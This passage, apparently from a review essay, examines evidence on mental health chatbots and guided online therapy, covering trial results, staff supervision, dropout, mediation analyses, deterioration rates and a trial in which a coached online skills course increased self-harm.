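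Perhaps neither treatment did much. Sixteen minutes with a workbook is very little therapy, and people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by almost the same amount on the PHQ-9 in only four weeks. McFadyen and colleagues think the exercises did help, because people who used either version for longer improved faster. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using the exercises, and the trial had no untreated group to separate these explanations.

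McFadyen and colleagues, several of whom work for the app's maker, suggest that human supervision may be necessary for greater use of the app to improve symptoms. A coach might steer users towards the app's guided sessions, which explore a problem and then recommend an exercise. Users who completed more of these sessions had larger reductions in anxiety, but they had chosen the sessions themselves and may have been more motivated. The trial could not test whether a coach helps because neither group had one.

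### A chatbot against group therapy

In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomised 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai combines structured exercises with open conversation and daily questions about mood. Algorithms flag possible signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flags and respond if necessary.

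Students who used Kai did better than those in group therapy by 2.1 points on the GAD-7 (1.6 to 2.6), and better than those on the waiting list by the same amount. The average Kai user improved by only 0.9 points, and the rest of the difference arose because anxiety rose by about 1.2 points in each of the other groups. Kai may still have protected students from whatever was making the others more anxious, since randomisation should have exposed all three groups to it equally. But the group therapy left students as anxious as the waiting list did, so it is a weak standard for human help.

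The results for depression were less favourable to the chatbot. Kai users scored 1.9 points better on the PHQ-9 than students on the waiting list, but their 0.7-point lead over group therapy was not significant after correcting for multiple outcomes. Three months later, Kai users were still less anxious than both other groups, though only 64% of the students answered the follow-up questionnaire.

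Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as other students, and their anxiety fell more. Shoshani and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who felt they had little support from others. Perhaps a chatbot can partly replace a guide's attention, at least for people who get little attention elsewhere. Lonely students may also have had more free time, or a greater need for help of any kind.

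Not every chatbot trial has found a benefit. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes a trial in which a chatbot did not help women during pregnancy and after birth.

### Why the pooled effect is smaller than Therabot's

A 2026 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* pooled 20 randomised trials of generative AI. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found an effect on depression of 0.21 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), a reduction of roughly one point on the PHQ-9. The interval widened to include zero (−0.04 to 0.46) when the researchers used a version of the Knapp–Hartung method. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not significant. Fourteen trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk.

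Therabot's effect on depression was nearly three times as large as the pooled effect. Much of the difference could be due to Therabot being compared with a waiting list. Krieger and colleagues estimate that this kind of comparison inflates a program's effect by 0.24. Subtracting that from Therabot's 0.58 leaves 0.34, which is inside the interval around the pooled effect.

Trials with students had similar results. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, chatbots beat inactive or low-intensity controls by 0.41 on depression and 0.44 on anxiety. The review found no reliable benefit over control groups that also had a program to talk to, but that result comes from only two comparisons, and its interval includes substantial effects in either direction.

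The trials also differed in who took part and how much they used the chatbots. Therabot's participants had clinically significant symptoms, while Kai's were on average only mildly depressed and anxious, which left less room for improvement. Therabot's users spent just over six hours with it, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre. Limbic Care's users spent about one hour. The results of the 20 trials varied more than chance alone would explain, which is consistent with such differences.

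Users who rate their own symptoms and know which treatment they had may exaggerate the benefit, as in the trials of human guides. Reviewers treat this problem very differently. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covered 11 trials and judged none to have a high risk of bias, even though all relied on users' answers to the PHQ-9. The review still rated the certainty of the evidence on symptoms as very low, because the results were inconsistent and imprecise and some unfavourable trials may have gone unpublished.

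Yesil also reports that generative chatbots improved engagement and showed more empathy than rule-based ones. The Limbic Care trial shows why this doesn't establish a clinical benefit, since users may enjoy a conversation, return often and feel understood without becoming less depressed than they would have with a simpler program. These trials mostly tested older language models than those available now, so the results could improve, but better conversation alone would not be evidence of that.

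### What the staff may have contributed

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials and found a small benefit for depression and no significant benefit for anxiety. In explaining why participants cannot be blinded to their treatment, the review mentions that health professionals helped deliver the treatments and provided support or supervision. A pooled effect for chatbots can therefore include the effect of staff involvement that nobody measured.

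The four large trials described above differ widely in how much staff did:

| Chatbot | Main human work during treatment | Compared with | Difference in favour of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Staff read every reply and contacted users | Waiting list | 3.5 points (PHQ-9) |
| ieso program | Coordinators called fortnightly, with clinicians available | Matched waiting patients | 3.5 points (GAD-7) |
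| Kai | Clinicians reviewed automatic flags | Waiting list | 1.9 points (PHQ-9) |
| Limbic Care | Researchers read weekly reports of health problems | Workbook | None |

Effects were larger in the trials where staff did more, but this doesn't show that the staff caused the difference. The Limbic Care trial, which involved the least human work, was also the only one here that gave its control group a similar treatment. Limbic Care might have looked much better compared with a waiting list. The trials also differed in their participants, length of treatment and software.

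Therabot's published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much its staff could have affected symptoms. If each of the 28 staff interventions reached a different person and lowered that person's PHQ-9 score by an extra five points, the average across all 106 users would fall by 1.3 points. Even on this generous assumption, 2.2 of the 3.5 points would remain unexplained. Staff could also have helped indirectly. If participants knew researchers were reading their conversations, they may have felt safer or more accountable and used Therabot more.

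Human contact may explain more of the ieso results. Everyone had a long clinical assessment beforehand and regular calls that resembled minimal coaching, which could account for some of the improvement even with a mediocre chatbot. To learn what the chatbot added, ieso would have to offer another group the same assessment and calls, with ordinary online lessons in place of the chatbot.

Staff matter much more for safety than for average symptoms. If nobody had acted on the 15 safety concerns in the Therabot trial, the average PHQ-9 score might have been almost the same, but one of the users involved could have come to serious harm. The absence of serious harm in a closely watched trial is evidence about the chatbot and its staff together, so a company that copied the software without the staff could not rely on that evidence.

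The number of times staff stepped in is a better guide to what unsupervised software might do than the number of people harmed, but it doesn't show how many harms staff prevented. Some of the 15 users might have phoned a friend or a crisis line on their own, and some of the 13 inappropriate replies might have done no damage. Staff may also have missed other poor replies. Researchers should report every intervention, what prompted it and how long the user had waited, so that others can judge what would have happened without it.

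### Randomising the staff

None of the trials described here randomised people to the same chatbot with and without staff. Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, found 39 eligible chatbot trials published between January 2017 and October 2025. But researchers have usually varied the software rather than the staffing. For instance, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a chatbot designed for therapy with a general-purpose one and with no intervention.

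A factorial trial could measure the value of a guide and the value of a reviewer at the same time. Everyone would use the same chatbot, and researchers would randomise each person twice, once for each kind of human help. This produces four groups:

| | Reviewer reads every conversation | Clinicians see only automatic alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly call from a guide | A | B |
| No guide | C | D |

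If the letters stand for each group's average improvement, the effects are:

guide's effect = ((A − C) + (B − D)) ÷ 2

reviewer's effect = ((A − B) + (C − D)) ÷ 2

Suppose PHQ-9 scores fell by 6 points in groups A and B and by 5 in groups C and D. The guide would have reduced symptoms by one extra point, and the reviewer would have had no effect on them. The researchers would apply the same formulas to uncorrected poor replies, missed emergencies and serious adverse events, which the reviewer might affect much more than the guide.

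The design could also show whether one job makes the other less necessary. Ines might mention some strange advice from the chatbot in a weekly call, and her guide could correct it. A reviewer would then prevent more harm among people without a guide than among people with one. To test this, researchers can check whether the guide's effect is the same in both columns of the table (A − C = B − D).

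For this to work, guides and reviewers have to keep separate jobs. Guides should not read transcripts, and reviewers should contact users only to correct a reply or respond to danger. If a reviewer began to encourage users, groups A and C would both have a guide of sorts.

Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers leave users in danger for the sake of a comparison, so all four groups would need automatic alerts and clinicians who answer them promptly, as in Graupensperger and colleagues' study. The trial would measure what full reading adds to that minimum, but not what happens when a company provides no emergency cover.

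Researchers would also have to stop the benefits of review from spreading to the other groups. If a reviewer found that the chatbot gave bad advice about fasting, and the developer corrected it for everyone, groups B and D would become safer too, and the reviewer would appear to add less than they did. One solution is to leave the software unchanged during the trial, except for urgent repairs. Another is to randomise whole clinics, each with its own copy of the chatbot, so that a correction reaches only the clinics whose reviewers found the fault. The second option is more expensive, but it would include the benefit of correcting the faults reviewers find, which is one of the main reasons for checking software.

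At the end, assessors who do not know which group each user was in should grade a sample of transcripts from all four groups. Otherwise, the groups with a reviewer will seem to have more poor replies because someone was looking for them.

The trial would need about 625 people with a guide and 625 without to detect an effect of 0.16, the average benefit of a guide in Oey and colleagues' review. It could also use the same 1,250 people to test whether a reviewer improved symptoms by that amount, which is the design's main advantage. Testing whether the guide's effect differs by 0.16 between people with and without a reviewer would require about four times as many people.

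Detecting a difference in harms would also require a large trial. If a reviewer reduced the share of users with a serious event from 2% to 1%, researchers would need roughly 4,700 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. A company with many users but too few reviewers to read every conversation could start with that half of the experiment. It would randomly choose whose conversations the reviewers read in full, keep the same emergency cover for everyone and compare the two groups' outcomes.

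## Dropout and whether human contact prevents it

People complete more of an online program when they have a guide. This fits the theory of supportive accountability, in which users keep going because they expect someone to ask about their week. But completing more of the program probably explains only a modest part of why guided users improve more, and little good evidence shows that it causes any improvement.

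### Three measures of dropout

Researchers speak of "dropout" when people miss a study's final assessment, when they leave a program unfinished, and when they no longer open an app. The rates can differ widely for the same users. Imagine that 100 people sign up for an eight-lesson program on their phones. After eight weeks, the researchers send a final questionnaire and check who has opened the app in the past seven days:

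| Progress through the lessons | People | Answered the final questionnaire | Opened the app in the past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all eight | 40 | 36 | 8 |
| Stopped part-way | 45 | 27 | 4 |
| Never started | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 12 |

Study dropout was 30%, but 60% of people left the program unfinished and 88% stopped opening the app. The 88% includes 32 people who finished every lesson and may have had no reason to come back. Thirty-four people answered the questionnaire without finishing the program, so a trial can have good follow-up even when participants receive little treatment.

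Real studies show similar gaps. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* (Forbes, Keleher and colleagues, 2023), a review funded by the drug company Otsuka, covered 94 studies. On average, 44% of participants completed every module, participants completed 61% of the modules, and 30% of participants left the study. Each average comes from a different subset of the studies, because few reported all three.

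### Completing the program

*Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions for mental health* (Musiat, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies, mainly of programs for depression and anxiety. Guidance increased the amount of the program that people completed by 0.29 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.40) and multiplied the odds of finishing by about 1.65. If 40 of every 100 people would finish alone, about 52 would finish with a guide.

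Forbes and colleagues found a wider gap. In studies with human support, 47% of participants completed all the modules, compared with 29% in studies without it. But only six studies of unguided programs reported this figure, compared with 27 studies of supported ones, and the programs differed. Support could also mean as little as one call to help someone get started. Supported users spent slightly less time in their programs (3.8 hours, compared with 4.2), perhaps because those programs were shorter.

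A Dutch trial avoids most of these problems. In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, researchers at the University of Amsterdam randomised 801 students to iCBT with personal feedback, the same program with automated feedback, or care as usual. Counsellors spent about 30 minutes on feedback for each session. Inactive students in both online groups received up to three standard reminders a week.

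When counsellors gave personal feedback, 26.9% of students completed at least seven of the eight sessions, compared with 15.5% of those who received automated feedback. The counsellors had less influence on whether students began, since they commented on finished work. Nearly a quarter of their students never completed a session, compared with 31% in the automated group.

People may not need detailed feedback to keep working through a program. *The Influence of Human Support on the Effectiveness of Digital Mental Health* (Renfrew, Morton and colleagues, 2021) describes a pooled analysis of three trials of stress programs for employees. Some participants received written feedback on their exercises, while others had someone who only monitored their progress and sent reminders. Both groups completed more modules than participants who could only ask for technical help, and the two groups did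 not differ significantly from each other.

### Study dropout by level of support

The 2026 network meta-analysis measured study dropout, not adherence. The last column below assumes that 15 of every 100 people would do so under care as usual:

| Support level | Risk ratio against care as usual | Study dropouts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal coaching | 1.13 | 17 |
| Therapeutic support | 1.20 | 18 |
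| Full coaching | 1.49 | 22 |
| Technical support | 1.61 | 24 |

The other three levels fell between 1.33 and 1.61. Every kind of iCBT lost more people than usual care, although the intervals for minimal coaching (0.88 to 1.46) and therapeutic support (0.98 to 1.48) include 1, which would mean no difference. People in usual care may drop out less because they have no program to tire of and no skipped lessons to feel awkward about.

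More people dropped out with full coaching than with minimal coaching, by a ratio of 1.32 (1.02 to 1.72), which is harder to explain. The interval only just excludes 1, so among this many comparisons the result could easily be chance. Perhaps users who have fallen behind also find it easier to face a coach who only encourages them than one who expects to see their work, though therapists comment on homework too, and few people dropped out of therapeutic support.

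The order also changed over time. In trials that followed people for three to 12 months, programs with no support had the lowest study dropout (1.02), and support on demand had the highest (1.58). The researchers warn that people may answer questionnaires because of their relationship with the research staff, whatever they think of the program.

Study dropout was generally lower in trials with human contact before treatment, though screening may explain this too.

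Adding a guide to the same program can reduce study dropout, at least for a while. In the depression trial analysed in *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*, 12.6% of guided and 22.7% of unguided participants missed the post-treatment assessment. At follow-up, 58% of all participants missed the assessment, and the groups no longer differed significantly.

### Where guidance kept no more people

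*Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (Linardon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten trials that directly compared guided and unguided self-help. The odds of study dropout were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.97, 0.66 to 1.44). But the interval is wide enough that if 25 of every 100 guided users dropped out, the number for unguided users could be anywhere from 18 to 32.

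Guided users nevertheless had fewer symptoms at the end, by 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39), so the guides must have helped other than by keeping people in the study. Linardon and colleagues suggest that guided users may practise more between contacts, or have a chance to check their understanding of the material. Practising more would still be a kind of adherence, but counting final questionnaires cannot detect it.

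More personal contact can also put people off before they start. Renfrew, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Three Modes of Human Support on Attrition and Adherence*, randomised 605 volunteers from a religious organisation to three versions of a ten-week wellbeing program. One group received automated emails, another also received personal text messages, and the third received the emails and an invitation to a weekly group video call. The volunteers had agreed in advance to accept any of these, but many withdrew when they learned which one they would get:

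| Support | Withdrew before starting | Starters who answered the final questionnaire | Everyone randomised who answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated emails | 22% | 66% | 51% |
| Emails and personal texts | 19% | 70% | 56% |
| Emails and video calls | 32% | 75% | 51% |

When everyone was counted, including those who never started, video calls kept no more people than automated emails did. Counting only those who started would make the calls look like the best way to keep people, because those who disliked the idea of a group call had already left. Among people who answered the final questionnaire, the three groups watched about the same number of the ten weekly videos (6.0, 6.5 and 6.8).

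Few people wanted the calls. Renfrew and colleagues report in their later review that 36% of those assigned to calls never attended one, and that only 7% of participants named calls as their preferred support. These volunteers were not seeking treatment for a disorder, so people with depression might value the contact more.

### App use outside trials

Commercial apps lose users much faster than most trials do. *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort Making Self-Help Digital Mental Health* cites one review in which trials of self-help programs retained between 40% and 100% of participants. The median Android app for mental health retained 3% to 4% of its users after 15 and 30 days. These figures measure different things, so in the invented group of 100, a trial could report 70% retention and an app company 12% for the same people behaving the same way.

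In *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026) followed 668 new users of Medito, a free meditation app. Of these, 28% were active on day 7, 19% on day 14 and 16% on day 30. Half meditated for a total of 16 minutes or less in the first month, though the median user had planned to do 300. People with more psychological distress tended to use the app slightly less.

On a typical day in that month, about 17% of Medito's new users were active, compared with 4% in the older Android data. But the people in the Medito study were probably keener than most, because they had all volunteered to complete a long survey within about a day of downloading the app. Meditation also has no natural end, unlike a course of treatment for depression. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that apps have become four times better at keeping people.

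People who download an app on their own drop out more often than trial participants, so a guide might make a bigger difference to them. But the guide would have to contact them early, since most of Medito's users were already inactive after a week.

### Whether staying longer explains the benefit

Supporters of human guides often argue that guides work by keeping people in treatment. This argument depends on contact with a guide raising adherence, which Musiat and colleagues' meta-analysis reasonably supports. It also depends on higher adherence causing people to improve, which is much less certain.

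*Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 13 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. People who used an app more tended to improve more, but the correlation was only 0.16 (0.09 to 0.21). It fell to 0.11 when the researchers added seven trials that had reported a non-significant correlation without giving its size, and counted each as zero. Even at 0.16, differences in use account for less than 3% of the variation in improvement.

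Suppose the whole correlation is causal. The effect of a guide that runs through adherence would then be roughly:

0.29 (guide's effect on adherence) × 0.16 (link between adherence and improvement) ≈ 0.05

That is about a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9, and less than a third of the 0.16 by which guided treatment outperformed self-guided treatment in Oey and colleagues' anxiety trials. The calculation combines different programs and conditions, so it gives only a sense of scale. The true link could also be stronger than 0.16, because logins and minutes are crude measures of therapy and don't show whether Ines used what she learned when she was dreading a party.

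The correlation may also exaggerate the effect of adherence. If Ines feels better after the third lesson, she may decide that the program works and carry on. Her improvement would then have caused her adherence. Motivation can produce the same pattern by making people more likely both to finish and to recover. *Motivation and Treatment Credibility Predicts Dropout, Treatment Adherence, and Clinical Outcomes* reports that in a trial of an online relaxation program, people's motivation and confidence in the treatment predicted both how long they stayed and how they fared.

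Other users leave because they are well. If Ines recovered after five lessons and stopped, she would count as a treatment dropout, while someone who was still struggling might complete all eight. Such cases weaken the correlation between use and improvement and could hide a real benefit of staying. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using only total use at the end of a trial. They would at least need to measure symptoms and use every week to see which changed first.

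Comparing regular attenders with other participants can be misleading. In Renfrew and colleagues' trial, people who attended seven or more video calls improved more in mood and life satisfaction than those who attended fewer, but the group invited to the calls did not improve more than the other groups. The calls may have helped the minority who went regularly, but those people might equally have done well without them.

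Randomised trials have so far given little support to the idea that completing more treatment improves outcomes. In the Amsterdam trial, students who received human feedback completed more sessions, but their symptoms did not improve more. In the Helsinki trial, weekly phone calls raised completion but did not significantly reduce depression further. *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms* reports that 16 weeks of unguided treatment worked no better than eight, though adherence was low and many people may have made little use of the extra time.

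None of these results refutes the premise. The Amsterdam counsellors increased the average number of sessions from 2.5 to 3.3, or about 0.27 standard deviations. If the correlation between sessions completed and symptom improvement is 0.16, this increase would improve symptoms by only 0.04 standard deviations. The smallest difference a trial of that size could reliably detect is about 0.25, and nearly half of the outcome data were missing.

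### What mediation studies can show

A mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of guidance on adherence × link between adherence and symptoms)

Bur, Bielinski and colleagues (2022), in *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance*, applied this to data from 302 people with mild to moderate depression in the trial that had varied interviews and guidance independently. The total effect of guidance was 0.119 in standardised units, of which 0.034, or 29%, was mediated by adherence. This share is close to the rough estimate above.

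The researchers also measured the working alliance, which covers participants' bond with those treating them and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. The alliance two weeks into the program accounted for 21% of the effect of guidance. Adherence and this early alliance together accounted for 38%. Agreement on goals seemed to matter more than the bond, so a guide may help partly by convincing people that the program suits them.

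Because the trial randomised guidance but not adherence, it can show that guides increased adherence but not that adherence reduced symptoms. Bur and colleagues measured use over the full eight weeks, so someone who felt better in week three and then did more exercises would add to the apparent effect of adherence. They measured the early alliance well before the final symptoms, which makes it clearer which came first, but participants who were already improving may have rated the alliance more highly.

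The 29% estimate is also imprecise. The intervals for the total effect and for the part attributed to adherence both barely excluded zero. Almost a third of participants did not answer the final questionnaire, and guided participants were more likely to answer it. The analysis makes it plausible that adherence contributes to a guide's effect, but cannot establish how much.

### A test of whether keeping people is worth a guide's time

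Linardon and colleagues' review of apps calls for trials that randomly assign people to different amounts of use. Researchers cannot force anyone to practise, but they can randomise an incentive. Some users would work alone, some would work alone and earn a small payment for each lesson, and others would have a guide. If the payment affects symptoms only by getting people to do more lessons, then:

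benefit of one extra lesson = extra improvement in the paid group ÷ extra lessons in the paid group

For example, if paid users completed two more lessons and improved by one more point on the PHQ-9, each extra lesson would account for half a point of improvement. The assumption could fail if people clicked through lessons just for the money, so the researchers should also check whether users did the exercises.

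The incentive would have to be strong. If it raised adherence by 0.29 standard deviations, as guides do, and the correlation of 0.16 were entirely causal, the trial would need about 7,400 people per group to detect the effect on symptoms. If it raised adherence by a full standard deviation, or about three sessions in the Amsterdam trial, the trial would need about 625 per group.

If users who were paid completed many more lessons but improved no more than people working alone, preventing dropout would be a poor reason to employ a guide, though a guide might still be worth having for other kinds of help. If the extra lessons did reduce symptoms, the service would need to know whether a guide kept more people than cheaper methods such as reminders or payments. The Amsterdam results suggest that a guide can keep more people than reminders alone, since both online groups received reminders.

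The trial should count everyone from randomisation onwards and try hard to collect final symptom scores from those who leave. Without those scores, researchers could not distinguish users who left because they had recovered from users who left because the program was not helping.

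## Harm during treatment and how well trials measure it

Some people leave a program because they are getting worse, and trials often lose track of them. As far as researchers can tell, fewer people get much worse in online treatment for depression, with or without a guide, than in control groups. Researchers have far less evidence about suicide attempts and other rare events. One very large trial that counted them found more self-harm among people offered a coached online program than among those who received only usual care.

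### What counts as harm

Suppose Ines's PHQ-9 score rises from 14 to 20 during an eight-week program. Researchers would call this deterioration, a worsening larger than measurement error would explain. They usually test for it with the reliable change index:

reliable change index = (final score − starting score) ÷ (s × √(2 × (1 − r)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the starting scores, and r is the scale's reliability, meaning how closely people's answers agree when they fill it in twice and nothing has changed. A result above 1.96 counts as deterioration. With a standard deviation of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84, a PHQ-9 score has to rise by at least six points to count, so an increase from 14 to 19 would not, even if Ines felt much worse.

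An adverse event is any unwanted medical or psychological event during treatment, whatever its cause. If Ines goes into hospital with appendicitis in week three, that is an adverse event, and the hospital stay makes it a serious one. In the Limbic Care trial, more than a third of people in both groups reported an adverse event, so most of these events probably had little to do with the app.

The standard definitions of adverse events come from drug trials, and the list of serious events includes birth defects. Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, asked 20 experts how to adapt these definitions to digital treatment. Nearly all wanted suicide attempts and increased self-harm to count as serious even when the person doesn't go to hospital. Most (89%) thought short-term distress from facing a painful memory or a feared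 situation is part of therapy and should not count as an adverse event, though 83% wanted services to monitor it. The experts could become authors of the paper, and its author list includes employees of SilverCloud and Big Health, which sell digital treatment programs.

A patient can deteriorate or have an adverse event during treatment for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job, so neither outcome shows that the treatment caused harm. Researchers can estimate the treatment's effect by subtracting the rate of these outcomes in the control group from the rate in the treated group, but this gives only the net effect. If a program makes three people in every 100 worse and prevents five others from getting worse, the treated group will have two fewer cases per 100 than the control group, and the program will look harmless.

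A program can also do harm by delaying better care. If Ines spends three months on lessons that don't help, her symptom score may never rise, but she has gone that long without a treatment that might have worked. Few trials measure this. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* (Kerber, Beintner and colleagues, 2023) reports one that did, which followed 1,045 Germans for six months. It found preliminary evidence that the app, MindDoc, made people more likely to seek help, perhaps because it advises users with severe symptoms to see a professional. But the trial excluded people who already had severe symptoms, for whom a delay would matter most, and the app's maker employed at least one of the researchers.

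### Deterioration with and without a guide

Two studies have pooled individual patient records to measure how often people with depression deteriorate in online treatment. *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, 2016) covers guided programs. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) covers self-guided ones.

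| | Guided programs | Self-guided programs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 18 | 13 |
| Participants | 2,079 | 3,805 |
| Deteriorated in treatment | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Deteriorated in control groups | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Treatment against control (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.47 (0.29 to 0.75) | Odds ratio 0.62 (0.46 to 0.83) |

Deterioration was less common in both guided and self-guided programs than in their control groups. The difference between the two programs' rates, 3.4% with guidance and 5.8% without, does not show what the guides contributed, because the control groups differed too. It is fairer to compare each kind of program with its own controls, and then compare the results. The risk ratio was 0.47 for guided programs and about 0.64 for self-guided programs, the latter converted from an odds ratio of 0.62. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.73, with an interval of roughly 0.42 to 1.27.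 Guided treatment might therefore cut the risk of deterioration by more than half compared with self-guided treatment, or raise it by about a quarter.

The two teams also set different thresholds for deterioration. Ebert and colleagues used 7.7 points on the CES-D, a common depression scale, in every trial. Karyotaki and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each trial, and the overall spread of their participants' scores suggests that a typical one was nearer 11 points. Fewer people count as deteriorated under a higher threshold, so the two teams' raw percentages are not quite comparable.

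Missing final scores add more uncertainty. In the self-guided trials, 28% of treated participants and 22% of controls did not provide them. Karyotaki and colleagues estimated these scores by assuming that people who left fared like similar participants who stayed. Among treated participants who provided final scores, 6.1% had deteriorated. If about 17% of the treated participants who left had deteriorated, and the controls' rate stayed at 9.1%, the program's advantage would disappear. The data don't show that this happened, but the trials mostly did not record why people left.

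The benefit may also be temporary. Six to ten months after guided treatment, 6.0% of treated people and 5.3% of controls were reliably worse than before treatment, though only four comparisons provided data. In other settings, the evidence for even an initial benefit is weaker. *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence*, an analysis of online programs for perinatal depression, found no clear reduction in deterioration (odds ratio 0.80, 0.49 to 1.32).

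Ebert and colleagues found that guided programs might be riskier for people with little formal education, 10.2% of whom deteriorated in treatment, compared with 6.3% in control groups. Perhaps the text was hard to follow, and failing at the exercises left some people more hopeless. But the difference was not significant, and education was one of a dozen characteristics the researchers tested. People with little education were also about as likely as others to benefit. Karyotaki and colleagues found no link between education and deterioration in self-guided programs, where difficult text should have been a bigger problem.

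Trials also tend to protect people more than a service would. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Adults with Mild to Moderate Depression* describes a trial of the program E-couch in which 44 people, 21 in the treated group and 23 in the control group, gave answers that suggested a risk of self-harm. Clinicians contacted all of them and judged that none was in acute danger.

### The trial in which self-harm increased

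Most trials of online programs exclude people with frequent suicidal thoughts. Gregory Simon of the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute and his colleagues deliberately recruited such people. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes their plan, and *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports their results.

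Between 2015 and 2018, the researchers searched the records of four American health systems for adults who had reported, on the ninth question of the PHQ-9, thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days. They randomised 18,882 people to three groups before asking anyone for consent. Everyone kept their existing care, and the researchers never contacted the group that received only usual care.

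They invited the second group to an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), an intensive treatment for people who harm themselves. The skills were observing without judgement, observing painful emotions in the same way, acting against the urges those emotions bring, and slow breathing. Each skill had teaching videos, exercises and worksheets, as well as videos in which people who had had suicidal thoughts described how they used it. A coach sent messages for up to a year to praise practice and encourage people to come back.

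The third group was offered care management. A care manager regularly sent patients questionnaires about suicidal thoughts and plans, and advised each patient's own clinician how soon to see the patient. If someone had a specific current plan, the care manager recommended a specialist appointment within two working days.

The researchers then counted self-harm, fatal or not, in medical, insurance and death records over 18 months. The percentages below come from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). A hazard ratio of 1.29 means self-harm occurred at a 29% higher rate than under usual care.

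| Group | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3.1% | – |
| Care management | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Online skills with a coach | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The paper's abstract gives 3.27% for both usual care and care management, but 3.1% fits the number of events under usual care better. On these figures, offering the skills course led to about eight more people harming themselves for every 1,000 people offered it. The three groups had 540 events in total, including 45 deaths.

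The increase may be smaller than 29%. The interval only just excludes 1, and the trial had about 6,200 people per group, fewer than the roughly 8,000 needed to detect a difference of this size reliably. When a trial is somewhat too small for an effect, significant results tend to exaggerate it. The skills group also had non-significant increases in severe self-harm, which led to hospital admission or death (1.34, 0.94 to 1.91), and in a broader measure that included some injuries not originally recorded as self-harm (1.17, 0.97 to 1.41).

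According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, the three groups used other mental health services about equally. Clinicians therefore had similar opportunities to notice an injury in each group, so the skills group's higher count of self-harm is unlikely to reflect only a difference in recording. The similar use of services also counts against the idea that the course kept people away from other care.

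Simon and colleagues suspect that the course discouraged people who found it inadequate. Of those offered it, 39% took part actively and 2% continued for more than nine months. Self-harm was most common among people who started and then stopped within three months, and least common among those who declined at once. But the researchers did not randomise people to stop early, and someone in growing distress may be more likely to try a program and then give it up. The same pattern appeared with care management, which did not significantly increase self-harm overall, so early stopping may be a sign of risk more than a cause of it.

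### Why a coach was not a safeguard

Self-harm rose in this trial even though the coaches had master's degrees in mental health fields and 14 hours of training for the project, six of them on assessing suicide risk. Many services treat contact with a person as a safety feature in itself, but the coaches' main job under the trial's plan was to encourage people to use the course. Regular checks for suicide risk were part of the care managers' work and were not listed among the coaches' duties.

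The coaches also learned little about how people reacted to their messages. Simon told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that a team cannot know this without real-time feedback, and that it "should not continue to reach out to a patient who finds it unhelpful". Supportive accountability carries a similar risk because it involves monitoring, which Mohr and colleagues warned can demoralise people. Someone with frequent thoughts of suicide could take a friendly reminder about an unopened lesson as a sign that they have failed again.

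However, the trial cannot show whether the coaches did harm, because nobody received the course without a coach. The lessons may have done harm that the coaches were too distant to notice, in which case closer contact might have helped. Or the repeated messages may have done the harm, in which case automatic reminders would do the same. A fourth group that took the course without a coach would have helped to separate these explanations.

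The care managers watched for danger, but their group did no better than usual care. In comments reported by Psychiatric News (2022), Simon and colleagues limit their conclusion to these low-intensity versions of care management and DBT, especially when a health system offers them to everyone with frequent suicidal thoughts. They do not conclude that health systems should stop looking for suicide risk. The results show that having qualified staff is not enough, and that a service needs evidence of safety for the people it admits and the job it gives its staff. They do not show that coached iCBT is dangerous for people with milder problems.

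### How seldom studies report harm

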